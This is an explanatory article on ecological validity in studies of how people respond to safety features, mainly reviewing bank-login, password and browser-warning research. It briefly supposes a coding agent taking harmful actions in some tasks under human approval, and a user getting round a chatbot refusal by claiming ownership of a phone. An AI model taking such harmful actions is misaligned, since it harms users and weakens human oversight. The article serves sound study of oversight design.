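# Ecological validity in human-subject studies of AI safety features

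## What makes a study of people predict real behavior

Ecological validity is the degree to which behavior in a study matches behavior in the real setting the study is about. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have argued for decades over whether people act in a laboratory as they do at home or at work. It matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because several features meant to prevent harm work only if a person reacts in a particular way, and most of the evidence on how people react comes from volunteers who knew they were in a study.

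Refusals are one such feature. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get into his girlfriend's phone, and the chatbot declines. He may drop the idea, but he may also ask again and claim the phone is his, or try a different chatbot. Warnings also depend on how people respond. Many chatbots display a warning under the text box that the system makes mistakes and that users should check important facts, but this protects only the users who check. An oversight interface is the screens and controls a person uses to check, approve or stop an AI system. A programmer uses one when a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on its own) asks for permission to delete a folder. If she clicks "yes" without reading the request, it doesn't protect her from a mistaken deletion.

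### Why testing the model alone falls short

The usual way to test an AI model is to send it prompts written by researchers and score each answer by itself. This is enough to check whether the model produces illegal content, how often it refuses, or whether a warning appears when it should, but it can't show what a person does after seeing the answer.

Interactive evaluations follow people through whole exchanges with a system and measure its effect on them. A student who talks to an AI companion every day for months may come to rely on it for decisions, even if each reply passes a safety test on its own. A fixed set of prompts also treats all users alike, although novices, experts and people in distress ask different questions and use the answers differently. The resulting score describes only the text, so a grader can mark a reply as manipulative, but researchers need an experiment on people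 to learn whether it would change anyone's mind. Once experiments have tied certain wording to an effect, researchers can go back to inexpensive text-only tests and count how often that wording appears. A study in which volunteers each rate a single reply is not interactive, because they are still judging text.

Most model tests don't closely resemble real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% of the benchmark papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

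*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper is about how much AI helps people do harm, but the design suits oversight just as well. Suppose an agent working alone takes a harmful action in 10 tasks out of 100, and in 9 out of 100 when a person must approve each step. The approval prompt has then prevented harmful action in one task out of 100, which testing the agent alone could not have shown.

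### Ecological, external and construct validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, times and systems. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. For example, researchers might show students a new warning and record how many click "Go back". The study has poor ecological validity if the same students would click differently on their own laptops. It has poor external validity if the result holds for students on their laptops but not for pensioners, or not for next year's version of the software. It has poor construct validity if the researchers call the click "understanding of the risk" when half the students pressed the button because it was the bigger one.

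Authors define the types of validity differently. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how access to AI changes human performance, use construct validity broadly to cover the participants and the setting as well as the measure. Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as part of construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short, artificial tasks as a threat to external validity. The same problem may therefore be described as one of construct, ecological or external validity.

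All of this is separate from internal validity, which asks whether a difference between two groups really came from the thing the researchers varied. A study can pass that test and still be useless. One of the interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, worried about exactly this: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" (Uplift is the improvement that access to AI brings.)

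### What Brunswik meant, and what the phrase means now

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s, used it in a narrower sense, to mean how well a cue indicates a state of the world. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, give the example of guessing a stranger's age. The guesser cannot see age, only hair color, skin, posture and clothing. Each of these correlates with true age to some extent, and that correlation is the cue's ecological validity. Brunswik distinguished this from "cue utilization", the correlation between the cue and the guess. People can rely heavily on clothing, for example, even where it is a poor sign of age.

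On this basis, Brunswik objected to the experiments of his day. Researchers trained rats with food always behind a black door and never behind a white one, which gave door color an ecological validity of 1. Cues in nature are rarely that reliable. He proposed "representative design", in which researchers first define the situations to which they want a result to apply, then sample those situations as carefully as they sample people.

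A safety warning is a cue in this sense. Suppose that one warning in 20 signals a real danger on people's own computers, while every warning does in an experiment. Participants are right to heed the warnings in the experiment, but the same people may ignore warnings at home, where ignoring them is right 19 times out of 20.

The modern meaning of "ecological validity" is usually traced to Martin Orne. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the phrase to mean "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations", and in a footnote credited that meaning to Brunswik, who had meant something else. In *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, Kihlstrom (2021) defends both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment, and the example of the warnings supports this.

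Holleman, Hooge and colleagues argue in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (2020) that "ecological validity", as now used, means almost nothing, and that researchers use it to dismiss experiments without saying what is wrong with them. They cite a dispute from the late nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike timed hungry cats as they learned to escape from boxes. A critic named Mills objected that cats could not behave naturally in such small enclosures. Thorndike replied that Mills had identified no specific defect in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Holleman and colleagues agree with Thorndike. They argue that "the real world" does not identify a setting, because nobody has specified its properties. If researchers record how seldom two people look at each other while baking a cake together, they learn about attention during cake-baking, but not whether the result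 extends to other encounters.

The entry on ecological validity in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, is less critical and treats changes in a word's meaning as harmless. But it too describes researchers who use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's, and it favors judging the setting, the stimuli and the responses separately.

Researchers studying a safety feature can be specific about its real setting fairly easily, because the maker of a warning usually knows which screen it will appear on and who will see it. What probably matters most in that setting is whether the task is the user's own, what they stand to lose, how often a real hazard appears, how many prompts they have already dismissed that day, and whether they think someone is watching. A laboratory may be a good place to study how people react to unfamiliar software but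 a bad place to study how they react to software they have used every day for two years.

### What taking part does to people

In many studies, participants play an invented person, using a made-up password and somebody else's money. Role-play bias is the change in behavior that occurs because the invented person, rather than the participant, bears the consequences. Researchers measured it in 2007 by comparing bank customers who used their own accounts with participants who played a role. Even a convincing performance is weak evidence of how participants would really behave. When Orne asked people who could not be hypnotized to pretend that they were, they fooled trained hypnotists.

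Priming means telling participants, or letting them infer, that the study is about safety or security. A person who has just read a consent form about "responses to online threats" will look for threats she would not notice on a normal workday.

Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can infer what the researcher expects, and which therefore shape their behavior. Orne saw the typical volunteer as a "good subject" who wants the study to succeed and works out how to help. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. His team then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Participants kept going for hours even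 when they had to follow a card instructing them to tear up each finished sheet. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, but a more careful experiment pointed the same way. Participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Some had a red panic button, while a comparison group of 10 had no button and heard that they were control subjects. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, though only 6 of the differences were significant, even at the lenient 10% level. An approval prompt in a study of AI safety may similarly suggest to participants that there is something to fear.

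Orne held that no experiment can be free of cues about its purpose, and proposed ways to gauge their influence. In one, researchers describe the procedure to people who don't take part, then ask them what the study is for and how they would behave. If their answers match what real participants did, the cues alone may explain the result.

It is unclear how strong demand effects are today. In one of the trials in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, participants picked up on hints about the hypothesis. In one group, 85% believed that the researchers expected most people to favor quitting a job, compared with 32% of a group given the opposite hint. But the participants' own moral judgments did not shift significantly. *The Game Within the Game*, a paper on video game research, cites a meta-analysis in which demand effects varied widely from study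 to study. People who take part alone online may care less about pleasing a researcher than Orne's students did. Even so, priming could still affect them, because it changes what people notice whether or not they want to please anyone.

A deception study hides its purpose, or its existence, from participants until it is over. This is the obvious way to prevent priming, but it raises some ethical concerns and does not always work. Orne found students so used to being misled that they distrusted even honest psychologists. He also described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants who have seen through the deception keep quiet and researchers avoid asking.

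### Four sources of evidence

Researchers control nearly everything in a laboratory. They can randomly assign people to different designs, make a hazard appear at a chosen moment, watch where people look and ask them afterwards why they clicked. Laboratory studies are therefore good for identifying the causes of people's behavior and their reasons for it. But sessions are short, the stakes are usually small, and the participants are often stand-ins for the real users. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

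Online studies run in the participant's browser, typically with crowdworkers, who earn a fee per task through a platform. Researchers can recruit far more people for the same money and so detect smaller differences between designs, but they can't see what else participants are doing. Some studies also simulate the AI instead of using a real system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how far people rely on AI advice, found that about a third of them did this.

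A field experiment randomly assigns different designs to real users during their ordinary activity. It can show that a design changes behavior in real use, which makes it the best single type of evidence for most of the questions here. It is hard to arrange because someone who controls the product or workplace has to agree, and any hazard that researchers plant must be harmless. Paskov and colleagues also note that the longer and more lifelike a trial is, the more likely people in the comparison group are to pick up the treatment from coworkers or find it themselves.

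Telemetry is the usage data that software sends to its maker during normal use. It covers very large numbers of people behaving as they normally would, and it captures events too rare for any experiment. A browser maker can use it to measure the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that people dismiss to continue. The data does not show why people clicked or whether they were wrong to, since some of them will have known that the site was safe. If two designs reached different users, researchers cannot tell from the data alone which design is better. The company also owns the data, so outsiders see only what it chooses to publish.

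### Levels and rankings

A level is a rate, such as the share of people who heed a warning. A ranking is the order of two or more designs. A study can get one right and the other wrong. In an invented example, researchers test warnings A and B on 100 people each in a laboratory, and later learn what happened in real use.

| | People who heed A | People who heed B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
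| Real use, first scenario | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Real use, second scenario | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

In the first scenario, the laboratory results were far from the real rates at which people heeded the warnings but still ranked the better warning first, while in the second they ranked the worse one first. A ranking tends to hold outside the laboratory if the laboratory setting changes the results for both designs by a similar amount. It may not hold when the setting already provides what one design adds. For example, if B works better because it catches the attention of people busy with other work, a study whose participants have nothing else to do won't show that advantage. If all 100 participants heed both warnings, the study can't rank them.

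Whether a study must predict the actual level of a behavior or only rank designs correctly depends on the decision it informs. A designer choosing between two options needs only the ranking. A company that considers its agent safe because a human approves every command needs the actual catch rate (the share of hazards a person stops), and the rate measured in a laboratory may be far too high.

Many studies report their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. If 60 people in 100 heed A, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and if 40 in 100 heed B, they are 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the odds for A divided by the odds for B, here 2.25, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. The number of people who heeded A is only 1.5 times the number who heeded B. In the first scenario of real use, the odds ratio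 is 2.43, close to the laboratory's figure, although half as many people heeded A. Readers of a paper that gives only odds ratios can therefore miss a large error in how many people heed A or B.

Some general evidence suggests that the direction of a result is more reliable than its size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a project in which analysts reanalyzed data from published studies in the social and behavioral sciences. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate. Because the project compared analyses of the same data, it provides little evidence about whether laboratory results hold in real life. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, states that it is not yet known whether trials of AI assistance in biology overestimate or underestimate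 real-world effects.

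## Bank log-ins and passwords when people play a role

The warning against role play in security research rests largely on one experiment with 67 bank customers, which Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) reported in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. They wanted to know whether customers notice signs that a bank's website is fake, and whether people playing a role are as careful as people whose own account is at risk.

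Several American banks had just introduced site-authentication images. A customer picks a picture when she signs up, and from then on the bank displays it above the password box. A simple fake site doesn't have the picture, so the bank tells customers never to enter a password when the picture is missing.

### The experiment

The researchers put up flyers around Harvard offering $25 to people who would "help make online banking better". Everyone they accepted already banked online with the same bank. Of the 67 participants, 61 were students, none of them in computer science or engineering. Each person sat alone in a classroom with a laptop whose screen nobody else could see.

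Nineteen people used a test account to play a doctor doing banking errands on a Sunday afternoon. Another 20 played the same doctor but were primed with an extra paragraph in their instructions, which said the doctor had chosen this bank for its security features and wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The remaining 28 logged in to their own accounts and got no hint that the study was about security.

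Everyone did five tasks in the same order. The first was to count the cash machines in a zip code, which needed no log-in, and the second was to look up the account balance after a normal log-in. The last three each required another log-in, and each time the researchers planted a clearer sign of an attack:

- In the third task, the lock icon and the "https" in the address bar, which indicate an encrypted connection, were missing from the password page.
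- In the fourth, a notice (with "maintenance" misspelled) replaced the customer's picture and explained that the bank was upgrading the feature.
- In the fifth, a full-page warning copied from a test version of Internet Explorer 7 replaced the password page. It mentioned a possible attempt to "fool you" and recommended closing the site, and participants had to click past it to log in.

The table shows how many people entered the password anyway. The totals shrink because when the researchers could not confirm a person's response to a task, they excluded that person from that task and all later ones.

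| | Role play | Role play, primed | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and "https" missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

Nobody reacted to the missing lock, and only two people, both using their own accounts, reacted to the missing picture. The groups differed visibly only at the warning page, where 56% of unprimed role players, 71% of primed role players and 36% of customers using their own accounts went on to enter a password. Everyone who saw the warning page had already encountered two other clues, so these figures do not show that it works better than the picture.

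Asking people to log in to their real bank accounts under a simulated attack requires care, so Schechter and colleagues allowed themselves to deceive participants only by making them believe they were less safe than they really were. A program on the laptop removed the security signs before the page reached the browser, but it kept its own connection to the bank encrypted and checked that the bank's site was genuine. It recorded whether someone submitted a password, but not the password itself. For the tasks, participants reported only whether a number, such as the pennies in their balance, was odd or even.

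### How strong the role-play result is

Schechter and colleagues concluded that role players were significantly less careful than people using their own accounts. They scored each participant by the number of clues he or she ignored before first withholding the password, so someone who always logged in scored 3. They then compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. Pairing each of the 35 role players with each of the 22 own-account users gives 770 pairs. The role player ignored more clues in 334 pairs, the own-account user ignored more in 104, and the two tied in 332. The P value was 0.037, which means that if the groups were alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100.

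That comparison combines the primed and unprimed role players. Comparing only the unprimed role players with the own-account customers is cleaner, because neither group had a hint about security, and that difference is not significant (P=0.184). The primed group did differ significantly from the own-account customers (P=0.038), which is odd, since a reminder to protect the password ought to make people more careful. Schechter and colleagues thought this might be chance, as the two role-playing groups did not differ significantly from each other (P=0.489). They also suggested that the extra paragraph strengthened the effect of playing a role by saying more about the doctor. Combining the groups gives a better estimate, because it includes more people, as long as the paragraph had no effect. Otherwise, the combined figure mixes the effect of the paragraph with that of role play.

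*Common Pitfalls in Writing about Security and Privacy Human Subjects Experiments* (Schechter, 2013) advises researchers to correct for the number of tests they run, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Schechter's own 2007 paper compares groups four times. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125, and neither of the paper's significant results meets it, though this correction is harsh when comparisons share participants, as these do. Schechter (2013) also warns against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, so the P value of 0.184 doesn't rule out an effect of role play. With 18 people in one group and 22 in the other, the test was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect.

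At the warning page, 63% of all role players entered the password, compared with 36% of customers using their own accounts. The gap is 26 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 52 points, so role play might have made almost no difference or might have more than doubled the share of people who entered the password. For the unprimed role players alone, the gap is 19 points, with an interval of −11 to 50 points, where a negative value means that role players entered the password less often than own-account customers.

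The result also depends on how one counts three own-account customers whom Schechter and colleagues left out. These customers said they had entered their passwords after the warning page, but according to the logs they had not. Schechter and colleagues noted that leaving them out may have made the own-account group look less vigilant than it was. If the logs were accurate, 8 of 25 (32%) in that group entered their passwords, and the gap grows to 31 points. If the participants were right, 11 of 25 (44%) did, and the gap is 19 points, with an interval that includes zero.

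The method of assigning people to groups is a further weakness. The researchers assigned them in rotation, with more places for some groups than for others (weighted round-robin), and split up acquaintances who arrived together. This is probably not a serious problem, but random assignment would have protected better against groups that differed from the start. The researchers also turned away five customers who could not remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions. Role players had these details on a sheet of paper, so this presumably excluded only people due to use their own accounts. A few role players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers still counted them as role players, which would tend to make the measured gap smaller.

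Together, the results show that role play probably makes people less careful about warnings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Later authors have often left out that uncertainty. For example, Kelley and Bertenthal report the role-play finding in *Real-World Decision Making* without mentioning the weaker comparison.

### Patrick's objections and the replies

The experiment compares role players with customers who used their own accounts, but those customers were also in a study. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), Andrew Patrick, who liked the research, argued that the setting made everyone look more careless than they would be at home. If he was right, fewer than 92% of customers would ignore the missing picture at home and fewer than 36% would ignore the warning page, and role players are even further from real behavior than the 26-point gap suggests.

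Patrick's main argument was about demand characteristics. Participants had come to help improve online banking, and each sheet gave them a banking task. Someone who refused to log in would fail the task and might feel she had let the researchers down. The researchers had promised to pay people who stopped early, but Patrick did not think this removed the social pressure to finish. People who concentrate on a task also overlook what is around it. He added that people obey authority in experiments, citing Stanley Milgram's studies, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If people will hurt someone else on a researcher's instructions, they may well risk their own bank accounts. The clues also grew stronger step by step, and people may accept a risk in stages that they would refuse all at once.

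Patrick also thought the most cautious people had excluded themselves. Three refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data, and he suspected that some of the five who said they had forgotten their log-in details were making an excuse.

Allan Schiffman, who worked with one of the experimenters and had reviewed drafts of the paper, replied in *Not The Emperor's New Security Studies* (2007). He accepted that task focus and obedience were real problems, but was sure that people also ignore the lock icon outside the laboratory. He found the argument about self-exclusion less convincing. Someone who doesn't want researchers to see her bank balance won't necessarily check for a picture before she types a password. Only 3 of the 88 people who came forward had cited privacy, and it would be strange if none of the 88 had really forgotten a password.

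If all three people who refused had taken part with their own accounts and withheld their passwords when the picture disappeared, 23 of 28 customers would still have entered theirs, or 82%. Adding the five who forgot their details makes it 23 of 33, or 70%. The finding that most customers ignore a missing picture therefore holds even under Patrick's least favorable assumption, although the rate would be lower. The warning page result is more sensitive to the missing people, since the same eight would bring the share who entered the password down from 36% to 27%.

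Patrick also complained that the researchers never checked whether participants thought they were taking a risk. Schiffman answered that if users don't realize that a missing picture means danger, that is the finding. This is a good answer if people are equally unaware of the danger at home. It doesn't work for a customer who knew what the missing picture meant but assumed that nothing bad could happen in a Harvard classroom. The consent form gave her some reason to think so, because it promised that the researchers would not record sensitive information. A few questions after the last task might have distinguished customers who didn't recognize the danger from those who felt safe in the study.

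Patrick may also be wrong about the direction of the overall error. Schechter and colleagues noted that participants might have been too careful because they knew someone was observing them, and some may have guessed that the study was about security. At home, a customer with a bill due that day has a stronger reason to continue than a volunteer reporting whether a date is odd or even. Nobody had records of how the bank's customers behaved in real attacks, so there was no way to tell which errors were larger.

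Patrick proposed a better version, in which participants would draw up an investment plan and need to log in to their bank to list what they owned. The log-in would then be a side issue, as it usually is in life, and refusals to log in would count as results instead of grounds for exclusion. Each person would face only one attack, so the study would need many more people, preferably not all students. Schechter seems to have taken the criticism well. In his 2013 guide, he thanks Patrick for encouraging him to write it, and he advises researchers to consider whether participants knew that security was the topic, and whether they believed that a careless act or a failure to finish the task would have bad consequences for them.

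### Log-ins outside the laboratory

Some later researchers dealt with part of Patrick's criticism by letting people take part from home. For *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (2013), Lee and Bauer set up a website for an invented bank and hired crowdworkers, supposedly to test its direct deposits. Participants chose a picture, then logged in to report five deposits over at least five days, and kept the money as their pay. At the last log-in, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture. Of the 482 people who finished, 73% entered their passwords anyway.

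People using an invented account at home were thus more careful than Schechter's customers using a real account in a classroom, 92% of whom had carried on without the picture. Role-play bias alone would produce the opposite result. The difference fits Patrick's view that the classroom made people compliant, but the studies differed in other ways too. Lee and Bauer's site told participants at every log-in not to enter a password unless they recognized the picture, and gave an email address for contact. Several people wrote to ask what to do, and the researchers told them to wait until the picture came back. One participant who did log in suspected a test and remarked, "I would never do so with my actual bank account." Only a handful of people made such comments.

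Lee and Bauer also tried to measure the effects of money and priming. In the control group, 75% of people entered the password. The figure was 78% in a group that received double pay, and 68% in a group that read that criminals had been attacking banking sites and that anyone whose account was broken into would not be paid. Neither difference from the control group was significant. Lee and Bauer took the pay result as some evidence that people would behave the same way with the larger sums in their real accounts, but doubling a crowdworker's fee is weak evidence for that. Each group had only about 40 people, so the data on priming are compatible with anything from a 26-point fall to a 12-point rise.

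Kelley and Bertenthal also used pay as a substitute for risk. They had crowdworkers judge as fast as they could whether websites were safe to log in to, and took 10 seconds off their bonus for logging in to an unsafe site and 20 for backing out of a safe one. These penalties gave people a reason to be accurate but reversed the relative stakes, because a real customer has much more to lose from logging in to a fake bank than from leaving the real one by mistake.

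A study with real accounts produced a very different result. Herzberg and Margulies followed students over several semesters on the system they used to hand in coursework, where many logged in hundreds of times. They reported that students who had to click on their picture before logging in detected 70% of attacks. Lee and Bauer put the figure for pictures alone at about 60% and explained why it might be too high. The students took computer science courses, knew that attacks were coming, and earned bonus points for catching them. Herzberg and Margulies also excluded the 26% of students who did not try to detect attacks. If all of those students had missed the attacks, the detection rate would fall from 60% to roughly 44%.

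| Study | Account | Setting | Warned of attacks? | Did not log in, or detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schechter and colleagues, own-account group | Real bank account | Classroom | No | 8% |
| Lee and Bauer, all groups | Invented bank, real pay | Own computer | One group only | 27% |
| Herzberg and Margulies, interactive picture | Real coursework account | Normal use | Yes, with bonus points | 60–70% |

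These levels range from 8% to about 70% for much the same safety feature. The spread matters in practice. A commenter on Patrick's article pointed out that pictures cost a bank very little, so even an 8% cut in fraud losses might be a bargain. To judge that, the bank needs to know the level in real use, which none of the three studies gives.

Role play can distort a comparison of two designs even when both groups play the same role in the same room. Schechter and colleagues thought that role play might still be useful for such comparisons, which Karlof, Tygar and Wagner called "a dangerous conclusion" in *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols*. They were comparing two ways for a website to recognize a customer's new computer. In one, she answers personal questions, such as the name of a favorite teacher. In the other, she clicks on a link in an email. An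 attacker can defeat the questions by asking them himself, and the customer makes her mistake by answering as she normally does. To defeat the link, he has to talk her into something unusual, such as forwarding the email to him. A participant who thinks that every instruction comes from the experimenter may go along with this request, though she would balk at it at home. The email link would then look less secure in the laboratory than it is at home, while the result for the questions would change little, and this could reverse the ranking.

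Their design therefore avoids both role-playing and the laboratory. Participants believe they are in a study about predicting which movies will earn the most. They log in from their own computers for a week and collect between $20 and $41, depending on their accuracy. The money appears to build up in an account with a page for changing where it is sent, which suggests that a thief could redirect it. The attack comes after the fifth prediction, when most participants are presumably focused on the movies. Afterwards the researchers explain the deception and ask for consent again before using anyone's data. They acknowledge that the sums may be too small for participants to worry about and that participants may doubt that anyone would rob a university study.

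Karlof, Tygar and Wagner ran a study of this kind with 200 people and found the email link significantly more secure than the questions. They did not also run a role-playing version, so it is unknown whether the two methods would have ranked differently with role play.

### Choosing a password

Role play looks less harmful when people have to choose a password. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study*, compared the passwords that 645 students made up for a study with their real passwords. This is a better test in one respect than the bank experiment, where Schechter and colleagues could compare role players only with other people in the same laboratory, not with their own real behavior.

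Some students took part in a laboratory and others online, and the researchers primed only some of the students in each setting. Fewer than a third of the students behaved very differently from usual, and more than a quarter used a real password. Priming had no detectable effect. Students' own accounts of whether they had behaved as usual helped filter out unrealistic passwords. Such accounts are easy to collect in any study, but people can be wrong even about what they did a few minutes earlier, as were the three bank customers whose memories did not match the logs.

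These results can't be compared directly with the 26-point gap in the bank experiment, because they are the share of people whose passwords looked unrealistic, while the gap is a difference in how many people ignored a warning. The study also covered only students from a limited population and one kind of account, so their passwords may be weak evidence of how older people choose bank passwords.

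Still, there are reasons to expect role play to distort password choice less than it distorts responses to warning pages. Most people have a stock of passwords or a habit for making new ones, such as adding a number to a familiar word, and relying on these is easiest whether the account is real or not. In both cases, participants who expect to log in again also need a password they can remember. At a warning page, people weigh a possible loss against the trouble of stopping. If the account belongs to an invented doctor, they have nothing to lose but still have to finish the task, so they are more likely to click through. By the same reasoning, role play should distort password choice more when participants know that they will never need the password again, since they can then type anything that the site accepts.

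## Browser warnings in the laboratory and in real use

Researchers could not compare the bank study with what customers do in real attacks, but they can compare laboratory studies of browser warnings with real use because Firefox and Chrome collect telemetry on how people respond to the warnings. Several teams had already tested the same kinds of warning in the laboratory when the first large set of telemetry figures came out in 2013.

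### What a certificate warning means

When someone opens a secure website, the site's server sends a certificate that identifies the site. The browser checks that an issuer it trusts signed the certificate, that the name on it matches the site's address and that it has not expired. If a check fails, an attacker may be reading the traffic between the user and the site, for instance on a café's wireless network. The browser stops loading the page and shows a warning, which the user can usually click past.

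Most certificate failures probably have a harmless cause, such as a site owner forgetting to renew the certificate or a hotel's Wi-Fi log-in page interrupting the connection. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases from an attack. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites an earlier finding that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning. Clicking past a certificate warning is therefore not always a mistake.

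Malware and phishing warnings are much easier to interpret. They appear when a site is on Google's list of sites that spread malicious software or trick people into giving away passwords. The list contains very few errors, so almost everyone who clicks past one of these warnings is taking a real risk.

### Two laboratory studies

Sunshine and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look up information on websites and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. Firefox 2 showed a small dialog box. Firefox 3 had replaced it with a full-page warning that took several clicks to get past, while Internet Explorer 7 had a full-page warning that took only one. On their bank's website, 90% of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, where they had less to lose, the figures were 95%, 60% and 100%. Each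 percentage is based on a few dozen people at most.

The same team had shown certificate warnings to 409 people in an online survey, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. Either people overestimate their caution or something about the laboratory made them less cautious.

Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more representative group, who could use their preferred browser. On the bank site, 80% clicked through the warning in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. In a questionnaire afterwards, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. *The Lab Study Troubles*, a short account by LERSSE, the research group that ran the replication, describes a strong disparity between what participants did and what they said they would do in everyday life. The group was studying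 warnings and had not been looking for this disparity.

People gave these explanations just after ignoring a security warning, and they may have wanted an excuse. But the explanations fit Patrick's argument about the bank study, that volunteers feel they must complete any task the researcher gives them.

The two studies also ranked the designs differently. Sunshine and colleagues found that Firefox's full-page warning stopped far more people than Internet Explorer's, but in the replication it stopped slightly fewer. The replication's 8-point gap is weak evidence that Firefox's warning was worse. With 50 people in each group, for example, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The designs also had different kinds of users, because people chose their own browser. Still, if Firefox's design had a 35-point advantage, the replication should probably have shown some advantage too.

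### Telemetry on 25 million warnings

Akhawe and Felt recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. People clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9.1% and 18.0%. People clicked through certificate warnings more often, especially in Chrome. The table shows these rates alongside the laboratory results for the bank site.

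| | Firefox | Internet Explorer 7 | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine and colleagues, laboratory | 90% (version 2), 55% (version 3) | 90% | Not tested |
| Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, laboratory | 80% (version 3.5) | 72% | Not tested |
| Akhawe and Felt, real use | 33.0% | Not measured | 70.2% |

In the telemetry, users heeded malware and phishing warnings at least three times out of four. Many security experts were therefore wrong about these warnings when they concluded from laboratory studies that users ignore warnings almost regardless of what is on the screen.

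Click-through rates for certificate warnings in the laboratory and in real use can be compared directly only for Firefox. Its 2013 warning had the same layout as those in versions 3 and 3.5 but different wording. If the wording made little difference, the laboratory studies overestimated click-through by 22 to 47 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the gap to the artificial setting. Another likely reason is that everyone in the laboratory had instructions to get something from the site behind the warning. At home, many people presumably see a warning after following a link to a page they don't much care about, and they lose nothing by going back. The laboratory figures may be more accurate for people who need the site, such as someone who has to pay a bill that day.

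Laboratory studies do not always make people look careless. In an earlier study of phishing warnings, researchers sent fake emails to 60 people who believed they were in a study about shopping. Nobody who saw Firefox's warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's full warning. In real use in 2013, people clicked through about one in eleven Firefox phishing warnings. The comparison is loose because Firefox had redesigned the warning by then, and people who click through do not necessarily give away a password.

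The telemetry can't show which laboratory study ranked Firefox and Internet Explorer correctly, because it has no figures for Internet Explorer. Later experiments showed that much of the 37-point gap between Firefox and Chrome did not come from the design of the warnings. Chrome's figures therefore can't stand in for Internet Explorer's to confirm Sunshine and colleagues' ranking, even though both browsers' certificate warnings took one click to dismiss.

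### How the counting affects the rates

A click-through rate is a fraction, and what goes into it depends on the software as well as on the user.

Firefox offered to remember a user's decision to visit a site with a faulty certificate, permanently by default. Chrome did not store the decision and showed the warning again. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a woman who meets warnings on two websites. She leaves the first site but visits the second site nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same visits produce ten warnings, and she clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

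Chrome also blocked some sites completely when their certificates failed, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Users could not click past 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and Akhawe and Felt left these out of the click-through rates. Firefox's rate therefore included more warnings on important sites, where people are probably more careful. They calculated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap, if Chrome users would never have clicked through on those sites.

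Even a simple count can be wrong. Firefox at first counted warnings that filled the whole tab together with warnings inside a small frame on a page, which people might not notice. The click-through rate for certificate warnings was 4.3% with both kinds included and 33.0% for full-tab warnings alone. Only pre-release versions of Firefox had the corrected software in time, so the 33.0% figure comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome's figure, and from people who choose to use unfinished browsers.

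The data also came only from users who had agreed to share it, about 1% of users in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt suspected that these users worry less about privacy and click through dialogs more quickly than others, which would make the rates for all users lower than the measured ones. They could not check this because the browsers sent almost no information about who the users were.

The most serious gap is that nobody knows how many of the certificate warnings were false alarms. Suppose 95 of every 100 warnings are false and people click through 70, which matches Chrome's rate of 70%. They may have heeded all five real warnings, or they may have clicked through all five, in which case the warning failed completely.

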